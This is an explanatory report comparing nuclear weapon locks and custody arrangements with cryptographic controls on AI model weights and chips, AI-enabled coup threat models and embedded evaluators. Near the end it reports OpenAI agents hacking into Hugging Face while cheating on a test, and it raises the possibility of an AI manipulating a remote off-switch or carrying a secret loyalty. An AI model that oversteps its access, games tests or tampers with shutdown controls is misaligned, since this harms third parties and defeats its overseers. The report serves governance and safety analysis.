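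The administration gave Pakistan other help instead. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), a summary of Sanger and Broad's article, puts the cost at almost $100 million over six years. In 2006, Coll described offers of basic equipment such as Kevlar blankets and high-grade fencing. These items had ordinary uses, so they were easier to supply legally. They could help keep thieves away from a weapon but would not stop a thief from using a stolen one.

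Pakistan's secrecy limited what the Americans could achieve. By 2007 critics were asking whether its reluctance to reveal key details about the arsenal had weakened the programme. American officials had faced a milder version of this problem in Russia, where they could not enter many sensitive sites.

News organisations disagreed about whether the help extended to locks. In February 2004 NBC reported that American money was helping Pakistan to develop "secret authorization codes". CJR takes this to mean PALs, though the phrase could also describe codes that only authenticate an order. In early November 2007 Windrem wrote that the United States had secretly provided technology and training in 2003 so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs. Less than two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported the decision not to share PALs.

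The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The *Times* also reported that the United States had shared "ideas — but not technologies" about safeguards central to weapons security, but it did not say which country had received them. Windrem told CJR that American and Pakistani officials had held "table top" discussions about the mechanics and logic of PALs. He cited several unnamed sources in both countries and an unnamed former senior CIA official. Lewis concluded that the *Times* had "definitively" settled the question of whether the United States shared PAL technology. His conclusion is convincing for American devices, but it is still quite possible that the United States gave advice on how to build a lock.

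Islamabad's response does not rule this out. On 19 November 2007 the Foreign Office complained of a "distorted and exaggerated picture". Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reports that the Foreign Office spokesman described the cooperation as essentially "rudimentary training and ideas to strengthen security and surveillance". He said the equipment for tracing nuclear material was basic and meant to stop smuggling through ports and other exits. He added that Pakistan's "red lines" fully protected its own control and safety procedures. The government had good reason to play down American help because many Pakistanis were hostile to the United States.

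### Pakistan's own controls

Pakistani officials say the country has developed its own coded locks for its weapons. No outsider has publicly confirmed this, and the claim doesn't specify whether the locks are inside the warheads or how well they resist bypass. It is consistent with Pakistan's refusal of a foreign device and with Windrem's account of the discussions.

In 2007 Pakistan relied more visibly on storing the parts of its weapons separately. Kerr and Nikitin estimated that it had about 60 warheads. It reportedly kept their nuclear cores apart from the conventional explosives, and both apart from the missiles and aircraft. But the US Department of Defense thought Pakistan could probably assemble its weapons fairly quickly.

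The National Command Authority, created in 2000, decides on nuclear use. In 2007 it had ten members:

- the president, who chaired it and had the final vote
- the prime minister
- the ministers of defence, interior and finance
- the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff
- the heads of the army, navy and air force
- the director-general of the Strategic Plans Division

A decision to launch required consensus among the authority's members. The Strategic Plans Division, a military organisation, is the authority's permanent staff and runs the arsenal's security. The army, navy and air force each had a strategic command for the forces that would deliver the weapons.

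This arrangement resembles separate custody, but it separated the parts of the weapon more clearly than the people in charge of them. Nearly everyone in Pakistan who handled a weapon or its launcher was a soldier, whereas India's old system put civilian scientists between the armed forces and a complete weapon. Even the civilian half of Pakistan's authority was less civilian than it appeared, because Musharraf was both president and army chief for most of 2007.

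Screening was also uneven. Three intelligence agencies and the Strategic Plans Division checked key people in the nuclear programme every two years. But according to two Italian visitors in 2001, whom Squassoni cites, the most senior people did not undergo psychological screening and were monitored by their own organisations, such as the laboratory Khan had run.

### The command changes of 2025 and 2026

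Pakistan changed its military command in November 2025 with its 27th constitutional amendment. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and created a chief of defence forces. The army chief, currently Field Marshal Asim Munir, holds the new post as well as his own. The amendment also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, a four-star officer who oversees the operational integration of the strategic forces.

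Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif promoted Syed Aamer Raza to full general and gave him the new command in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). On 20 August the National Assembly passed a law on the defence forces and amendments to the National Command Authority Act of 2010. ETV Bharat's *Pakistan's National Assembly Passes 2 Bills Related To Military, Nuclear Command Structure* (2026) gives details of the defence forces bill, taken from a draft. About the nuclear amendments, it reports only that the government called them "a necessary process" after the constitutional change.

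Sources disagree about how the change affects nuclear authority. Outlook India's *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan* reports that the National Command Authority, now chaired by the prime minister, still has the final say over nuclear policy and use. General Raza's headquarters sits below the authority and brings together the strategic commands of the three services. Indian Defense News' *Pakistan's National Strategic Command Places Nuclear Control Under Asim Munir* (2026) claims that the change bypasses the authority and leaves the prime minister with only an informational role.

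The second account is weaker evidence because it repeats another Indian outlet's report about a rival country's army and cites no legal text that removes the prime minister's authority. But it may be partly right about practice, since a prime minister can keep the legal authority to decide on nuclear use while the army gains more physical ability to act without him.

The effect on custody is even less clear. Indian Defense News writes that the new command manages both the nuclear stockpile and the missiles, with support from the Strategic Plans Division. If so, one general would oversee both the people who hold the warheads and the people who would fire them, even if the warheads were still stored separately. Outlook India mentions only the three services' strategic commands.

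The defence forces bill could also make custodians less independent. Its draft let the chief of defence forces retire, discharge or retain members of the armed forces, apart from officers appointed under Article 243 of the constitution. A serving officer guarding warheads might then depend on Munir for his career, which would make it harder to refuse an irregular order from him.

No public proposal to share locks with Pakistan or India appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. Because of the reorganisation, such a proposal would also raise the question of who in Pakistan would keep the codes, which the American debate after 2001 largely passed over. If the prime minister's office held them, a lock could give civilian leaders a physical check on the army, which they do not get from chairing a committee. If General Raza's command held them, the lock would still hinder thieves and disobedient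 crews but would not restrain the generals. A foreign supplier could recommend the first arrangement but could not enforce it without keeping some control over the lock, the kind of control Pakistan feared a kill switch would give.

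## Cryptographic controls on AI models and chips

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a readable copy and enough computing power can run the model. Theft is easy to miss because the original stays in place. AI developers protect the weights with encryption and approval rules, and could also divide the decryption key among several holders. Governments have concentrated on the specialised chips that run the models, since chips are physical objects that cross borders.

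### Encrypted weights on protected hardware

Encryption makes the weights unreadable to anyone without the key. This works well for a file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model at a practical speed. In confidential computing, it does so only inside a protected part of the hardware, which is meant to keep out even the machine's administrators. Suppose a developer rents machines from a cloud company:

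1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the cloud company and keeps the key on its own server.
2. As a rented machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer installed. The signed report is an attestation.
4. The developer's server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved.
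5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected hardware can read. The hardware then decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The developer holds the decryption key. Unless its server sends the key, neither the cloud company nor anyone who steals the disk can use the encrypted file. But the developer depends on the manufacturer to certify which hardware is genuine. If the manufacturer certified a fake chip, the server could send the key to a machine with no protection.

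An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The hardware will run an approved program even if a flaw in it lets users extract the weights. An employee who can edit the list of approved software could add a program that copies the weights elsewhere. Researchers with physical access to a machine have also weakened this kind of protection.

Customers can already rent machines with these features. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has offered confidential computing on its data centre chips since the H100 generation. In May 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, called for model weights to stay encrypted until they reach the chip. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for running models this way. A published design doesn't show how much of a company's computing uses it.

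### Approval by two people

Anthropic introduced stricter security measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any access to the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how attackers might steal advanced models, also recommends two-person approval. It advises developers to keep copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them.

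Suppose an engineer needs the weights to repair a faulty server. She files a request stating her reason and how long she needs access. A second authorised employee must read the request and approve it with his own security key before an access server gives her a temporary password. The password expires after an hour, and the server records what she does.

Neither approver holds the encryption key, which stays in a separate key store. Their approvals show that the requester has permission but decrypt nothing by themselves, so they work more like a nuclear authorization code than an enabling code. An administrator who controls the access server or the key store might therefore be able to bypass both approvers.

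The software that answers customers' questions constantly reads the model weights without anyone's approval. An engineer who could change that software while working alone could make it leak the weights. Anthropic's measures therefore included tighter control over software changes and a list of the programs allowed to run on staff computers.

Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill a million megabytes. A thief could copy it in less than two minutes at 10,000 megabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which would give the company time to notice.

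OpenAI said in June 2024 that it also requires more than one person to approve access to the storage for its research models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were both describing their own practices, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the second person examines each request or approves them all out of habit. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, so the company did not claim that two approvals would stop a well-placed employee with an accomplice.

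### Dividing a key with secret sharing

Secret sharing divides a key so that a set number of holders must combine their shares to recover it. For example, a key can be divided among three holders so that any two of them can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

The example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. For a negative number, one adds 11 until the result is between 0 and 10, so −8 becomes 3. Suppose the key is 7. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and uses it as the slope of the line 7 + 3*x*. Each holder receives one point on the line:

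- at *x* = 1, the share is 7 + 3 = 10
- at *x* = 2, the share is 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- at *x* = 3, the share is 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

The key is the value of the line at *x* = 0, and two points are enough to find it.

| Shares combined | Slope | Key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 2 − 10 = −8, which becomes 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which becomes 7 |
| 10 and 5 | 5 − 10 = −5, which becomes 6 over two steps, or 3 per step | 10 − 3 = 7 |

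A single share reveals nothing about the key. The first holder knows only that the key plus the slope equals 10. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 4 with a slope of 6, and each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope. Because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven keys remain equally likely. Real systems use the same method with a key of nearly 80 digits and a correspondingly large prime in place of 11.

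Unlike a nuclear code split between two officers, the key survives the loss of one share. If each holder independently has a 1 in 100 chance of losing a share in a given year, the chance that at least two of them do is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. With two holders who must both take part, the chance of losing the key would be about 2 in 100. The same sum applies to theft, so if each share has a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen, a thief also has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting two.

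As with a split nuclear code, the protection ends once the holders combine their shares. To decrypt the weights in the ordinary way, they have to enter the shares into a computer. Whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key, so the scheme no longer prevents a single party from holding it.

The holders could rebuild the key inside protected hardware and erase it after use. They could also use threshold cryptography, in which each holder's computer performs part of the decryption and the full key never exists in one place. Even then, the decrypted weights end up on some machine, and whoever controls it may be able to copy them. Threshold methods are better suited to signing a document, because the finished signature doesn't have to stay secret.

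Secret sharing is well established for other keys. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, can split its master key into five shares, any three of which unlock the program. Secret sharing is still mostly a proposal for the weights of leading AI models.

### Chips that need a licence

Requiring two approvals or dividing a key can't stop someone who already has an unencrypted copy of the weights. That person still needs chips to run the model, and several proposals would give a government or manufacturer some control over those chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed a security module on each AI chip that could require a renewable licence.

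The licence is a short message that identifies the chip and sets an expiry date or a limit on how much the chip may compute. A regulator or the manufacturer signs it with a secret key. The chip needs only the matching public key to check the signature. When the licence runs out, the owner asks for another. If the licensing office has learned that the chip was smuggled, it refuses, and the chip stops or slows down.

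A chip smuggled at a random moment during a 90-day licence would keep working for 45 days on average. A one-day licence would cut this to half a day. But if the licensing office lost its connection for two days, the one-day licences would expire and every lawful chip would stop as well.

Intel has already sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Those customers had little reason to spend millions of dollars defeating the lock. The institute noted that phones and games consoles have similar security features, but recommended more research before anyone relied on them against well-funded opponents who have the chips in their own buildings.

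In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for the British government research agency ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed a more ambitious system than a simple licence, which only determines whether a chip may run. A "guarantee processor" would monitor what the chip does and enforce updatable rules, such as a limit on the computing power for one training run. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor against tampering.

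*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several ways to build such a system. Engineers could change a chip's existing software, add parts to machines already in use, or build the protection into new chips. One design reuses the network interface, the part through which chips exchange data. Changing the software would be quickest, but an owner might change it back. Protection inside the chip would be harder to remove, but would have to wait for a new generation of chips. Neither these proposals nor compulsory government licences have been tried on a large commercial fleet of chips.

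### Measuring where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to general use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip answers with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that takes 2 milliseconds therefore comes from at most 300 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. If a chip that is supposed to be in southern Malaysia is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, its reply to that server would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

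A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, so it may cause a false alarm, but it can't make a distant chip look close. To fool the server, a smuggler could extract the chip's secret identity key, which the manufacturer certifies, and put it in another computer near Singapore. The method therefore depends on the hardware keeping that key secret. If the chip doesn't answer, it keeps running, and the checker only has a reason to investigate.

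Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is a small sum compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. Transformer reports that smugglers moved about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months.

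### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), customers install a small program that sends data about their chips' temperature, performance and condition to an Nvidia service. The program also uses attestation to check the chips' integrity, and its source code is public so that customers can inspect it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the tool uses network delays to help estimate where chips are.

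Nvidia's monitoring software can't switch a chip off. Jacobs also pointed out, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling while customers could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since made the tool harder to decline. In early November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool lets US Commerce Department officials check which chips a provider has and where they are. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

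Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by then. That is a small deployment, given that Nvidia's own cloud service runs on hundreds of thousands of chips. The customers who installed the tool had agreed to cooperate, so their use of it is little evidence of how well it would work against a determined smuggler. Nvidia has not said how it will punish a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

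### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require location checks by law. Before that, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill includes only tracking.

A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US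 Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, so in early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law but not yet in force.

The version that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would direct the Commerce Department to require, within a year, a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that the department can tell whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The requirement would not apply to chips in the United States, and the department could waive it if, for instance, it unduly burdened American competitiveness. Eastland reports that Congress made only minimal changes to the bill during the final negotiations.

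The June text allows on-site audits and certificates from trusted companies as well as messages to the chip, so the mechanism does not have to use cryptography. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares several methods and recommends combining them, for example by sending inspectors only when a delay measurement looks wrong.

| Method | What the checker learns | Main weakness |
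|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Which chips are in the building that day | Expensive, and the owner can move chips between visits |
| Video inspection | What the owner's camera shows | The owner can stage the scene or fake the video |
| Company certificate | That a trusted company has accounted for its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and records |
| Delay measurement | Roughly where a running chip is | Misses chips in transit, in storage or without a connection |

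Foster plans to propose the stricter measure again next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The measure would require each advanced chip to have an operating licence and verify it before going online.

### Is tracking feasible and secure?

The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American trade group for chip makers, opposed requirements for mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry groups had also argued that many data centres have little or no connection to the internet, so an outside server can't contact their chips.

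Foster says that Nvidia's representatives took a different view in private. By his account, when he discussed the technical requirements with them, they in effect answered "yes, of course we can do it", but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Its decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate and stay connected. Data centres without a connection could instead use the audits and certificates in the June text, at a higher cost.

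The trade group's objection still gives some reason to doubt that tracking will stop smugglers. A laboratory demonstration and use by willing customers don't show how often the checks will fail when someone with money and expertise tries to defeat them. The bill would have the Commerce Department study tampering and estimate the cost of defeating the methods on a large scale, but only after the first rules take effect.

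A related objection, made by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, is that location checks would create new weaknesses in chips that important systems depend on. Nvidia campaigned in August 2025 under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch is dangerous because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down many data centres at once. A location check adds much less risk if it uses an identity key the chip already has and can't stop the chip. But the server that collects the chips' responses would hold a list of where many of the world's most valuable chips are, and that list would be worth stealing.

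Supporters answer that the law rules out a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This goes further than the June text, which provides only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. The section doesn't ban chip makers from adding one, and it leaves the department's other export powers unchanged.

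Location checks also don't stop a Chinese company from getting round export controls simply by renting chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, because every chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. Congress has dealt with remote access in a separate bill, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese access to large groups of chips.

### The importing states' objections

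In July 2025, before the United States had required any such controls on chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no proof, and China has its own chip industry to promote. But a buyer can't easily confirm that a complex chip has no hidden functions, much as Pakistan could not have been sure that an American lock had none.

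Friendly countries also have reasons to object. A location server could reveal to a foreign government how many chips their companies have, and where. Some have laws that protect privacy or require data to stay in the country. The June text requires the Commerce Department to explain how its rules would work in such countries and to be flexible if necessary. The department must also say whether the United States could relax its limits on exports to some countries if the chips can be tracked, which would give their governments something in return.

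A compulsory licence is harder for an importing state to accept, because it would give the licensing office power to shut down data centres that hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on. A longer licence would give the importer months to negotiate before a shutdown. The signing key could also be divided between the exporter, the importer and a neutral body, with any two needed to issue a licence. The importer and the neutral body could then renew a licence even if the exporter refused. However, the manufacturer might be able to replace the chip's public key in a software update, so the importing state would need a say over updates too.

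## Which nuclear model fits controls on AI

Whether a control on AI looks more like a PAL or a separate custodian depends on who has the object, who has the key and whom the control is meant to stop. If an exporter, an importer and a neutral body share the key that licenses a chip, the control has features of both, because the chip has a lock and the people who can open it belong to separate organisations.

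### A published comparison with PALs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through the chips it needs, cites permissive action links as a precedent for one proposed control. AI chips would start a large training run, the computation that produces a new model, only after several parties had signed the job with their own cryptographic keys. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys. The paper calls the idea speculative and suitable, if at all, only for extreme situations.

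The paper describes permissive action links (PALs) as systems that need several authorized people to unlock a weapon. That description is closer to the two-person rule, since anyone with a valid code can unlock a PAL. The auditor and regulator in the paper's proposal would answer to different superiors, as separate custodians do, so the proposal resembles separate custody more than it resembles a PAL.

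According to the paper, shared control makes it harder for one party to do something dangerous alone, but it also gives every party with a veto great power over technical progress. This is the "always" side of the nuclear dilemma, because people who can refuse to open a control may also block its proper use.

### Chips and models in foreign hands

The United States first wanted PALs for weapons at allied bases, where the host might seize them. A licensed AI chip in a foreign data centre is in a similar position, because the host has the chip and the licensing office keeps the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licences for chips going to countries where theft or illegal re-export is more likely.

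*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) similarly argues that direct physical control of data centres would be the simplest method, but that economic pressure and strategic interests often put powerful chips in places with little oversight. NATO also put nuclear weapons in exposed places for strategic reasons, and locks made the risk easier to accept.

The same reasoning applies to models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the chip, possibly so that only certain other chips could decrypt them. A host who copied the file would then have something like a locked bomb.

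Separate custody is a poor fit for AI chips. A supplier could post its own guards at a foreign data centre, but they would be as badly outnumbered as the American sentry on the German airfield in 1960. The supplier also couldn't keep the chips in a depot until someone needed them, because the customer is paying to run them all day.

The weak point of the lock model is the quality of the locks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends chips that need regular authorization and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. It presents these as a way to make unauthorized use steadily harder and more expensive, not as perfect security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that present protections, such as confidential computing, were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights and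 do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with only a narrow interface to the outside. Until someone builds one, the locks on AI models are probably closer to the early PALs, which a skilled captor could bypass, than to category D.

### When the danger is the key holder

Locks don't restrain the people who hold the keys. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that AI more capable than humans could let a small group seize power. In one scenario, senior officials in an AI project or a government gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The officials use these abilities to build their power until they can stage a coup.

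Encryption would not hinder such a group if its members held the key, and could even help them by keeping everyone else out. The Soviet locks had the same weakness in August 1991, when generals on or close to the plotters' side controlled the codes. Those generals still needed officers and crews to carry out their orders. If AI systems did more of that work, fewer people would be able to refuse.

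Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a newsletter summary of their report, also calls for several independent groups to test whether models follow their rules.

Sharing a system among several groups differs from separate custody because none of them needs another's consent to use it. It is closer to the coup-proofing Quinlivan describes, in which a second army balances the first without holding its ammunition. Sharing the weights would also create more places to steal them from, and RAND advises developers to keep copies on only a few systems. Giving the other groups access over a network would avoid this, but the developer could then cut them off.

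A closer equivalent to separate custody would be an outside body that held the key and released it only for approved purposes. Such a body could restrain a company's leaders, but it would do less to restrain a government that could dismiss its members or order them to comply.

### Dividing a key among independent bodies

Secret sharing can combine the lock with separate custody. Suppose a developer encrypts an advanced model and divides the key into five shares, any three of which can decrypt the model. It keeps one share and gives the others to a regulator, a court, an audit firm and a university, so no single organisation can unlock the model. The holders can send their shares in seconds, whereas warheads in separate custody must be brought from a depot.

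The number of approvals determines how the scheme balances misuse against delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each body has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly approving a harmful use and a 1 in 20 chance of refusing a legitimate one or failing to answer. If the bodies decide independently and three of five must approve, the chance that a harmful use gets through is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

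The table compares this with other rules.

| Approvals needed | Harmful uses that get through | Legitimate uses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 3 million |
| Three of five | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 860 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 4 |

Giving each body a veto almost eliminates misuse but makes the model unreliable for everyone else. A majority rule is a better compromise, provided the bodies are independent. If the developer chooses the other four, or all five rely on its account of what the model can do, one lie could mislead them all.

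### One readable copy

A thief who defeats the lock on one bomb has one bomb. A thief who extracts readable weights from one computer can make as many copies as he likes, and neither the lock nor a custodian can do anything about them. Suppose 1,000 protected computers run the same model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting the weights escape. The chance that at least one does is

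1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or almost 1 in 10. A thousand bombs with the same individual risk would be just as likely to suffer a theft, but the owner would usually lose only one of them.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats copying as a crucial difference between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in a few places, whereas people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely. Trained models are software, and companies have a commercial reason to make them widely available.

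The code locks in Ukraine gave governments time to negotiate. Russian and Ukrainian officials could also check the serial number of each departing tactical warhead. A similar agreement to return stolen AI model weights would do little good, because nobody could show that the thief had kept no copies.

Chips are much more like warheads. Each is a separate object that a thief has to move, and a stolen model is of little use without enough chips to run it. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that each year a given level of performance takes less computation, and a dollar buys more computation. Chip controls therefore become less effective at containing a particular model as it ages, though the most capable new models may still need many chips.

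### Constant use and hidden purposes

A state releases a nuclear weapon once, if ever, while an AI service may answer requests all day. Spending one minute on each of a million daily requests would take about 2,100 approvers working eight-hour shifts. Independent approvers would therefore have to approve a whole training run or a period of operation. After that, they would have little control over individual uses, much like custodians who hand over warheads early in a crisis.

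Constant use also makes permission easier to withdraw. An enabling code is hard to take back, but an AI model needs working chips the whole time it runs. If the chips need a new licence every hour, refusing the next one stops the model within an hour. The Soviet system that reportedly switched its locks back on after a time limit worked similarly. A short licence would not help against a cyberattack that takes ten minutes, or against a copy running on unlicensed chips.

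Approvers would also have trouble telling what an AI system would be used for. Any request to release a warhead is extraordinary, so custodians know to examine it closely. A request to find weaknesses in a company's network might come from its security staff or from an attacker, and a key would work for either.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that approvers would have to know the relevant details of a training run, some of which might be private or commercially sensitive. It suggests research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof might show that a run stayed below a limit on computation, but it could not show what the model's owner intended to do with the model.

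Developers can put some of the judgment into the AI system itself, whereas locks on nuclear weapons cannot assess the purpose of an order. Petrie and colleagues suggest hardware that would let a model run only with particular safeguards in place. Forethought wants developers to adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups, including a rule that systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone bypass security. But whoever trains a model might give it a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group, much as a foreign lock might have an undisclosed second code. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code.

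### AI that acts against its limits

Nuclear locks and custodians guard weapons, which do not act on their own, but AI agents can. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so a lock that admitted only authorized users would not have prevented the hack.

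Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Independent approvers would therefore have to approve training and internal use as well as release. Their keys would also need protection from the AI, since *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an autonomous system could manipulate a remote off-switch. If several organisations held the keys on separate computers, the AI would at least have to break into more than one system.

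### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said these "embedded evaluators" should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

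Anthropic went further in carrying this out. In October six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, such as SecureBio, which reviews biological risks and needs approval to publish.

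None of these reported terms lets METR stop a training run, withhold a key or delay a release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. METR's staff are in much the same position as the eleven civilians at Site Baker, though unlike them METR can object publicly. The civilians could notice an irregular order and object, but they could not have held the bombs by force.

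According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal power over the bank, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) shows how much Anthropic can still withhold. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, which is a useful protection, but readers still have to trust its judgment on much of the evidence.

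OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with four groups. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers.
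- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases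 OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's account of the limits on access largely matches the others.

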